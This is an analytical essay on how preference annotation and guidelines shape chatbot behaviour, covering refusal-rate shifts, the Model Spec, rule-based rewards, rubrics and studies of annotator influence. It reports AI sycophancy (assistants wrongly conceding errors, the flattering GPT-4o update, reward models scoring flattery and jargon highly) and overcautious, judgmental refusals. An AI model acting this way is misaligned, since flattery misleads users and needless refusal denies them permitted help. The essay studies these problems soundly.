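*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, except near-ties, but used mainly the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the pairs themselves. This makes sense because a reward model needs to learn from many kinds of answer, including bad ones, while direct optimization on old pairs trains the model on answers it would now hardly ever write. When early rounds produced too many emojis and apologies, Meta corrected this without going back to annotators. The team filtered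 the data by rule and limited the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry".

### What is known of practice since 2025

Detailed public accounts of recent cycles are scarce. Lambert calls industrial RLHF closed, and outsiders mostly learn about it from annotators' reports. *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, is a useful exception, but it evaluates only versions up to April 2025, which Meta was optimising to keep people chatting. A developer of a coding assistant would revise its data for other reasons.

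Its twelfth version is an example of the whole cycle, from testing to revision. One reward model, based on users' conversations, scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high. Another, based on conversations inside the company, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried the new version on real users, those who chatted with it did so 2.9% less than before. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues changed the guidelines and the mix of data, and decided to distrust any version that won more than 65% of a reward model's comparisons. The next three versions did better and used fewer emojis. Because the team made all these changes together, nobody can tell how much the new guidelines contributed.

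Meta could also order a batch of data to fix a specific fault. The reward model gave higher scores to English replies even when users wrote in Hindi, so the team collected extra comparisons and added examples from real failures. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

A comparison applies only to two particular answers, but a rubric, such as a doctor's checklist for the sertraline question, can be used to score any answer, including one from next year's model. Once a model always meets every criterion, though, it has nothing more to learn from that prompt, so a new round needs new prompts even if last year's rubrics are still correct.

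### When the guidelines change between batches

All three older projects kept their old comparisons for training reward models. That works if every batch reflects the same idea of a good answer. But suppose a developer twice changes its guidelines on borderline requests such as the tapering schedule, and annotators compare a refusal with a helpful answer each time. The first guidelines are strict, the second leave the choice to the annotator, and the third favour helping with suitable cautions.

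| Batch | Comparisons | Share favouring refusal | Labels favouring refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidelines | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Second guidelines | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Third guidelines | 30,000 | 20% | 6,000 |
| Pooled | 60,000 | 40% | 24,000 |

The pooled figure of 40% matches no version of the guidelines, and training on the pooled data weakens the push towards helping. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a share p favouring refusal corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between refusing and helping. Refusal therefore scores 1.39 points below helping in the third batch alone, but only 0.41 below in the pooled data. The finished model won't simply refuse 40% of the time, because reinforcement learning pushes it towards whichever answer scores higher. Helping still has the higher score, but the gap is less than a third as large, so a refusal that is slightly warmer or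 longer than the helpful answer could easily outscore it.

The outcome is worse if the batch sizes are reversed. If annotators had made 30,000 comparisons under the strict guidelines and 10,000 under the current ones, 60% of the pooled comparisons would favor refusal, and training would push the model to refuse, against the developer's current policy. Any developer that changes its policy late in a project risks this.

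The guidelines might not account for the whole fall from 80% to 20%. Later models write better helpful answers, and annotators might have chosen more of those under the old rules too. The developer could test this by having annotators judge 500 pairs from the first batch again under the third guidelines, which would measure the share to within about four percentage points. A result near 20% would mean the guidelines explain the change, while 60% would mean most of it came from the answers, the prompts or the annotators.

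Relabelling all 30,000 older pairs is hard to justify unless the old answers are valuable in themselves, for example because specialists wrote them. It would cost $30,000 to $300,000, at Lambert's rough 2026 range of one to ten dollars a comparison. The new labels would follow the current guidelines, but the answers would still be the old model's. For about the same money, the developer could give the old prompts to the current model and have annotators compare its answers, which would update both the labels and the answers.

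Weighting batches by date requires no new annotation. If each batch counts half as much as the one after it, the three batches count as 2,500, 10,000 and 30,000 comparisons, and the share favouring refusal falls from 40% to about 31%, which is still above 20%. Dropping the first two batches brings the share to exactly 20% but discards half the data, including any useful comparisons on matters where the guidelines never changed.

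A developer can also avoid the problem by leaving the guidelines alone. Nie et al. say that each batch added to the earlier ones without contradicting them because their guidelines stayed the same. However, an early mistake then stays in the instructions, and Meta made an exception and changed its guidelines when the emojis became excessive.

A vendor can easily record the version of the guidelines beside each label at the time of labelling, but reconstructing it afterwards is very hard. Dates are a poor substitute because annotators don't all switch to new instructions on the same day. With the version on file, the developer can remove or relabel only the comparisons that a change affects. It could also train a reward model with the version number as part of the input and then have it score responses under version three, so that it still learns from the older batches about whatever hasn't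 changed. The record wouldn't show changes in the annotators themselves. Lambert points out that people's preferences drift during labelling and after it, so two batches labelled under identical wording can still conflict.

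## How do written instructions to annotators become a model's norms?

Changing the guidelines can reverse what a model learns about refusing, as the example of the tapering schedule showed. Someone at the developer first settles on a principle. Whoever writes the guidelines has to interpret that principle, and annotators have to interpret the guidelines when they apply them to particular answers. Training then converts the annotators' choices into a reward, which shapes the model's norms, the regularities in what it treats as good, acceptable or forbidden.

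### A published principle

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29, 2026, that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values. Its models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, support human agency and take care in what they do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an answer; supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves; and taking care includes following relevant professional norms.

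Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that few people would object to any of the five values and that they often conflict. In the earlier example of a user who wants a week-by-week schedule for coming off sertraline without seeing a doctor, harm minimization favours sending them to the prescriber, while human agency favours giving them the information. Care could favour either, depending on which profession's norms the model should follow.

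OpenAI settles some conflicts by rank, in what it calls the chain of command. Users and developers can override the defaults but not the hard rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision, gives an example of each. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule takes precedence. If a user asks the model to roast them, the request generally overrides a low-ranking default against abuse. The tapering schedule is harder to classify, because someone first has to decide whether it is dangerous enough for a hard rule to apply.

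For grey areas, the Spec has lists of considerations to weigh and short examples, most of them with one good answer and one bad. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan and mentions the heavy regulation. The bad one opens with ethical questions for the user to address first. The example has the same form as preference data, with one prompt and two answers, one of them marked as worse. An annotator could infer that a chatbot shouldn't make people justify a legal business, but the example doesn't settle whether it should make them justify stopping a medicine. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the examples added in October have obvious answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases.

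OpenAI also retired much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that "love humanity" and "be curious" were removed too, and that neither is merely a matter of style. Annotators who compare two answers still see the tone of each, and without a written rule they will judge it by another document or by their own taste.

OpenAI hasn't made public how much of the Spec reaches annotators. It describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read and debate. The company trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it, but its account of that process doesn't describe any annotator guidelines. One of its drafting standards is that a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the Spec. This standard would suit annotator guidelines well,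 because it is close to a test of whether two annotators would agree.

### A working set of instructions

The most detailed public example of working instructions is the set OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT and released in 2022. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the document was later deleted, and offers a recovered copy.

Annotators had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and OpenAI defined each word through examples. A helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask, and didn't assume that "football" was the American game. A truthful answer corrected false premises. For instance, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail shouldn't reply that the reasons are unclear. A harmless answer avoided bad real-world advice, among other things.

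OpenAI also told annotators that, for most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness when they conflicted. Annotators could rank a more helpful answer first only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

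However, this rule was for the final evaluation. When labelling training data for the same project, OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Suppose answer C gives the sertraline user an eight-week schedule with a line of caution, and answer D explains tapering but leaves the schedule to the prescriber. An annotator who thinks C is more helpful but riskier should choose C under the training instructions. Under the evaluation instructions, the same annotator, with the same opinion of both answers, should choose D however helpful C is, because medical advice is on the high-stakes list.

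This shows what OpenAI instructed and implies that some labels would flip under the opposite order of priorities. It doesn't show how much the order changed InstructGPT, because OpenAI didn't train a second model on labels made under the other order. The team was considering how to make the model put truth and safety first in some cases, mainly by teaching it to refuse, but worried that it would then refuse innocent requests.

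Annotators had more than the written instructions to guide them. Researchers answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and revised passages that had confused people. The researchers chose annotators partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. A new annotator with the same document but without the chat room might have labelled quite differently.

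Even careful instructions contain mistakes. For a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI asked annotators to rate how plausibly an answer continued a sentence on a scale from 0 to 2, but defined the scores from 1 (implausible) to 7 (excellent). A later paragraph described a plausible continuation as one that scores 2, which is the second-lowest score on the seven-point scale. Annotators had to work out what OpenAI meant, and most probably did.

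### What happens when instructions leave a gap

OpenAI documented a more serious gap two years later. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some annotators favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would have been useless to a user in Manila or Lagos. Many people would consider referring someone to a hotline the responsible answer, and nobody had told the annotators that the user might be anywhere in the world.

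The hotline example concerns rankings, and Mu et al. don't use it to measure a change in a model. They claim more broadly that annotators with vague instructions fall back on personal biases, and that models trained on the resulting data may become overcautious or judgmental. Anthropic's overcautious assistant, described in the previous section, comes closer to showing such a change, but there too the team inferred the cause from the data and didn't retrain the same model on data collected with differently worded instructions.

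The instructions can also create patterns that researchers later blame on the annotators. Earlier research on language-understanding benchmarks, many of which crowdworkers wrote, had mostly traced biases in the data to the annotators' own habits. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) finds that the biases start in the instructions that the datasets' creators designed. The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If a guideline illustrates good medical answers with three examples that all open with "I'm sorry you're going through this", annotators may reasonably conclude that good answers open with sympathy. The developer would then find the phrase throughout its data and might suspect the annotators of copying from one another.

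Some projects give annotators hardly any clear instructions. Annotators at Mercor told Dzieza that managers gave contradictory directions. Chris, a television producer who works there, said that people who asked detailed questions in the project's chat might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the caption "Use your judgment". Annotators who guessed wrong could lose their place on the project. It makes sense for them to guess what a reviewer will accept, and those guesses then become part of the data. These accounts describe how the work was run, but they don't show what any model learned from it.

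### Turning a policy directly into a reward

Mu and colleagues tried to remove some of the interpretation. They started from an instruction that a researcher might write for annotators who score refusals from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by a point. Any refusal that includes the forbidden content gets 1. The team realised that they could give instructions this specific to a model instead of a person.

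The method has several steps:

1. A content policy sorts requests into categories. The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.
2. A behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. The model should refuse briefly, refuse with empathy, or comply.
3. The researchers break each type of response into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request".
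4. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a given answer.
5. A formula weights those probabilities and adds them to the score from an ordinary reward model, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

In symbols, the total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + …

where R_help is the helpfulness score, each φ is the probability that one of the statements is true, and each w is its weight. Suppose a preachy refusal gets a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a plain refusal gets 1.0. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 for the preachy one and 0.1 for the plain one. If the weight on that statement is −1, the totals are 0.3 and 0.9, and training favours the plain refusal. A norm against preaching has become a number in a formula.

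The rule-based model scored 97.1 and the model trained with human safety feedback scored 91.7 on an F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and is low if either is low. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so by this measure the human safety labels did more harm than good. Better-written instructions might have improved the results from the human labels, but the experiment can't show this because it changed several things at once, including who did the judging, how finely the policy was divided up, and how the judgements entered training.

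People's judgement remained in the system at two points, in the grader's instructions and in the policy itself. The researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and adjusted the instructions by hand until the grader's verdicts matched theirs. The smallest model they tried as a grader judged about 44% of the statements correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin, and the largest about 94%. Even a clear policy can therefore produce the wrong norm if the grader misreads it. Mu et al. assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on the policy, and treat how they should reach agreement as outside the paper's scope.

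### Rubrics, and who settles their conflicts

Rubrics extend this approach to work that no safety policy covers and no program can check, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. Dzieza reports that AI companies are collectively paying professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for such work. The model is then trained to satisfy a specialist's opinion of good work. If a doctor writes "names the likely symptoms of stopping," the model earns credit for doing so, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons has to infer from thousands of choices that annotators dislike a missing warning.

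When a judge model grades answers against a rubric, the rubric's author has more influence over the trained model than an annotator who compares answers, and that influence is easier to inspect. Omissions also matter more. An annotator comparing two answers can object to a condescending tone even if no one thought to mention tone, but a judge model working through a checklist has no basis for penalizing it unless the author wrote a criterion for it.

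When criteria conflict, their weights determine which answer scores higher, and the result can be one that nobody intended. The sertraline rubric described earlier gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose it has one essential criterion, to advise against stopping the drug without the prescriber, and four optional ones about warmth and clarity. An answer that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0 out of 2.2, or 0.45. An answer that meets only the four optional ones scores 1.2 out of 2.2, or 0.55, so it ranks higher even though it omits the advice the doctor labelled "essential".

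Under a strict priority such as OpenAI's chain of command, however, no amount of helpfulness can justify breaking a hard rule. InstructGPT's evaluation rule was also partly strict, since helpfulness could never take priority in a high-stakes domain. A developer that converts a strict priority into a weighted sum loses the strictness unless it gives the top criterion more weight than all the lesser ones combined, or gives the lowest score to any answer that fails it. Mu and colleagues' sample instruction took the second approach for forbidden content.

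The specialist who writes a rubric may not be the person who settles conflicts between its criteria. A doctor writes the criteria, but someone at the vendor may have set the scale of weights for every rubric in the project, and a reviewer may have asked for more optional criteria. An engineer at the developer then decides how much the rubric's total score counts relative to other rewards. Together, these choices can determine whether a warm tone makes up for a missing warning, even if none of these people considered that question.

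### Three jobs an annotator might have

The question of whose standard annotators are supposed to apply underlies these conflicts. The three roles Coyne distinguishes, mentioned at the start, lead to different instructions for the same task. The table adapts Coyne's sample wordings to the choice between answer C, which gives the tapering schedule, and answer D, which leaves it to the prescriber. The evidence role has two rows because Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks.

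| Role | Possible instruction | Suitable annotators | How to check their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which answer better fits company policy on medical advice?" | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know about this drug, which answer is safer?" | Doctors and pharmacists | See whether they agree with one another |
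| Evidence about the community | "Which answer would most people find acceptable?" | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is not expected |
| Authority | "As a representative of the public, should a chatbot be able to give this schedule?" | A random, representative group | Agreement is not expected, and the developer accepts the result |

The four instructions could easily produce different labels. A pharmacist might find the schedule medically sound and choose C. Someone applying a cautious company's policy would choose D. A representative group of the public might split. Under the authority model, the developer would have to accept whatever label the voting rule produced, even if its own staff disagreed.

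In Coyne's reading, OpenAI used the extension model for InstructGPT. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement, which fits that aim. Anthropic's 2022 project was closer to the evidence model. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and didn't select them for agreement. Leaving the terms open was also a decision about instructions, and it gave the crowdworkers' own values more influence over the outcome. The current Model Spec looks like extension too, because OpenAI writes it and sets the limits within which developers and users give instructions, although the company collects public feedback on the text.

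Problems arise when researchers mix the roles without noticing. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It doesn't specify whether annotators should apply OpenAI's idea of harm, their own or their community's. Annotators will probably choose differently, and training then combines their answers to different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible but untested, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their work.

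Mixing the roles can also obscure who is responsible. A developer might remove every annotator who disagreed with its staff, then tell the public that its model reflects the views of a diverse group of people. Coyne compares this to laundering, because responsibility for the model's behaviour appears to pass to annotators who had no power to decide anything.

Coyne proposes splitting annotation by subject. Pharmacists would supply evidence on doses, the company would decide on tone because it owns the product, and a representative group would decide how the model handles political controversies. This costs more, and it leaves open what to do when the pharmacists' reward favours one answer and the company's favours another. Coyne replies that any system with a single reward already makes such trade-offs, usually implicitly, and that the same three roles can be applied to choosing the weights.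 That is fair, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. The split would at least make the decision visible, which is better than leaving it to a default weight.

### The link that outsiders can't check

OpenAI tests whether its models behave as the Spec describes. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, and reported that newer models complied better than older ones. It also concedes that its models don't fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach something that contradicts it, or miss rare situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI repeated the admission for the October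 revision and said it was looking for new training methods to help models internalise the principles.

These tests compare published principles with the finished model's behaviour. Lambert criticizes what happens in between, describing the link from data to behaviour as largely unaudited. Outsiders normally never see the instructions that buyers and vendors agree on, or most of the data, so they can't check whether a model reflects what annotators were told. If a chatbot declines to give the sertraline user a schedule, anyone can look up harm minimization in the Spec and find the refusal consistent with it. But they can't find out whether annotators had written instructions to prefer refusals, whether they preferred them on their own, or whether the model would have refused without any of their labels.

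## Do annotators' own tastes, language and values show up in the model?

Where the guidelines don't fully cover the sertraline question, one annotator may like a warm tone, another may like bullet points, and a third may think it irresponsible to discuss stopping the drug at all. Such preferences shape a chatbot only if the annotators differ from other people who could have done the job, the reward model learns that difference, and the finished model behaves differently because of it. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it established all three.

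The direct test would be to train two copies of a chatbot on labels from two groups of annotators, keeping everything else the same. None of the studies below did this, so this section combines their indirect evidence.

### Flattery

A sycophantic model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those models are obsolete, but the study is still useful because most of the team worked at Anthropic and could examine the human comparisons, the reward model and the training run.

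GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using those features correctly predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

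However, agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

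| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This seems a little generous to the annotators. The gaps look small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable, 40% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 70% in Community Alignment. When the answers did differ, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The largest gap in the table is for Chatbot Arena voters whose moral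 claims were wrong. The datasets also contain different prompts and models, so the differences between them can't all be attributed to the people.

Sharma et al. also tested whether Claude 2's reward model had learned to favour flattery. Anthropic had trained it on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The team gave it 266 misconceptions, each with a correction and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. It scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They probably couldn't tell which answer was true, since they weren't the ones being flattered. A pharmacist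 judging answers about sertraline would presumably make fewer such errors.

The effect on the finished model was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased, and it repeated more of its users' errors. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues think pretraining and demonstrations contributed as well. In a separate test, they had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made some kinds of sycophancy less common. They got better results by adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, which required no new annotations.

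Flattery can also arise without human comparisons. Bhattacharjee et al. trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a version trained with rubrics that played those values down. The team chose these values because they were likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Putting a matching user profile in front of the question, with no training, raised inappropriate agreement by seven points across 14 models. A chatbot's flattery is therefore poor evidence about its annotators unless other evidence links the two.

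### When users became the annotators

In the best-known case of feedback making a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, the feedback came from ordinary users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

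OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up is a kind of annotation made without guidelines by the person being flattered. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

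Before the new model's release, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. If it had given the testers' judgement more weight, it might have delayed the release.

This case comes closer than the laboratory studies to showing all three steps in a product that people used. It still isn't a clean experiment, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Training the update again without the thumbs signal would have been more convincing, but OpenAI reported no such test in its account.

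### Length, lists and jargon

Annotators' tastes in style are harder to separate from quality, because a longer answer may be better for reasons other than its length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by having a model rewrite answers. A plain sentence on the benefits of exercise became a wordier one, a list, or a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The team then rewrote each answer back, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. They made 100 pairs for each of five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and asked three people to judge each pair.

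Four open reward models and three chatbots acting as judges compared the same pairs of answers. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, a model's choice went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models were fairly accurate on lists, because people liked them too, but were wrong more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

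The team looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could easily learn that lists and jargon are signs of quality. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The people who judged those pairs hadn't labelled the training data, so part of the gap could be a difference between the two groups. But it looks as though reward models can amplify a slight lean in the data into a preference that most people don't share.

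Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% by training on extra pairs in which the padded or vague answer lost. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, though they cite earlier work in which alignment training easily amplified preferences for lists and emojis. Replacing annotators with AI judges wouldn't necessarily help, because the three chatbots chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

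### Did "delve" come from African annotators?

ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" led to a popular theory about its annotators. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes Alex Hern's version, published in The Guardian in 2024. Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had trained the model to write a little like them.

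The first part of the theory is doubtful. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific abstracts and looked for them in collections of text from several varieties of English. The words weren't especially common in any variety, though most of the collections had only about a million words. Ugwuanyi checked a larger body of news text and found that "delve into" was most common in parts of Asia, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and less common in Nigeria and Ghana. This doesn't refute Hern, because people may use the word differently in news articles and business emails, but it doesn't support the idea that the word is distinctively Nigerian.

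Post-training changes a model's vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51 times. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125 times per million. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, although the post-trained version had also learned from demonstrations.

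Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often recruit annotators there. Of these participants, 90% were in Africa. Each compared pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. After removing inattentive participants, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the words.

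They treat this as clear evidence of a preference, but the statistics are weaker than they suggest. Their main test counts all the ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the average differs from zero rather than from 50%, the relevant comparison. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors from an even split, which could easily be chance.

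If the preference is real, even one this small could matter. Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty described earlier has a known best solution, in which the odds of one answer over another depend on the share p of annotators who prefer it:

final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.524, the odds of the wordier abstract rise by a factor of about 2.6 when the penalty constant β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 120 when β is 0.02. Real training never reaches this solution exactly, and the formula assumes that the reward model has learned the annotators' preference perfectly. Still, the calculation shows how a taste that is barely detectable in the labels could become obvious in the model.

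The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether nationality affected the result. Four hundred Americans might have given the same result. Juzek and Ward list other possible explanations, including the participants' age and a habit of skimming unfamiliar text and taking impressive words as a sign of quality. They had also removed every abstract containing "delve", because people had begun to associate the word with AI. In their earlier study, 201 participants in India slightly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence.

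Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, comes closest to testing the effect of annotators' nationality. Scale AI closed its annotation platform Remotasks in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared word pairs in the models' writing with samples of Nigerian and American English. The two base models were about equally close to each variety. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English, with more "it is" and less "it's", and moved Llama 3.1 away from it.

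The comparison is ingenious, but it relies on Chooi's inference that Meta used Scale's Nigerian annotators for Llama 2. Meta also changed other parts of its training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American samples may contain different kinds of writing, which matters because formal writers everywhere avoid contractions. Post-training raised the count of "delve" from 1 to 7 in Llama 2's output and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1's, in samples of roughly 220,000 to 260,000 word pairs. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from so few cases, but the word became more common even in the model that probably had no Nigerian annotators from Remotasks.

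### Recognising individual annotators

A model can also learn the habits of particular people. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of language-understanding questions written by crowdworkers. In one of them, OpenBookQA, a single person wrote 24% of the questions. The team trained BERT, an early language model, to guess who had written each question. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect, at identifying the five most productive writers in another collection, CommonsenseQA.

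When Geva et al. tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions by five people whose work it had never seen, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. To check whether those people had simply written harder questions, the team took one productive writer at a time and moved 10 to 30% of that person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and a second collection, so the model had lacked familiarity with the writer's habits more than the knowledge needed to answer. The effect almost disappeared in the third collection, which had 400,000 examples from 380 people.

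BERT is very small by current standards. Choosing between two answers also reveals much less about a person than writing one, so the finding is most relevant to demonstrations and rubrics, where a few specialists may write most of the data in a narrow field. Geva and colleagues recommend testing a model on work by people who didn't contribute to its training data. If one doctor writes every rubric on antidepressants and also writes the test, the model may score well only because it has learned what that doctor likes.

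### Judgements of harm and values

The evidence that annotators differ is strongest for judgements of harm. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts that expressed prejudice against Black people as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which is strong by the standards of social psychology and corresponds to about a third of the variation between participants. Conservative participants also rated these posts as less racist.

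Race itself mattered less than beliefs. Black participants rated the same posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. A developer that balanced its annotators by race but ignored their beliefs could miss most of the difference in ratings.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and six people of different races and political views rated each post. The associations were in the same direction as in the first study but weaker. More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A moderation model trained on their labels might remove harmless posts by Black users and leave up racist posts about them.

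Sap and colleagues found a hint that annotators' values show up in PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. But this doesn't show who labelled the detector's training data, and a detector that misses subtle prejudice would produce the same pattern.

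Later research has found similar differences. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men's ratings of how safe a street looks miss risks that women perceive. Most of this work concerns labels for posts and images, and Sap et al. asked participants for their own opinions without defining toxicity. Annotators who follow a chatbot developer's detailed guidelines may differ less.

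*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) extended the question to chatbots. It collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples designed to match the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. It encouraged them to have conversations about values and controversial subjects, where people were likely to disagree, and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Each rating is linked to an anonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the person who gave it, whereas most preference data doesn't show what kind of person gave each rating.

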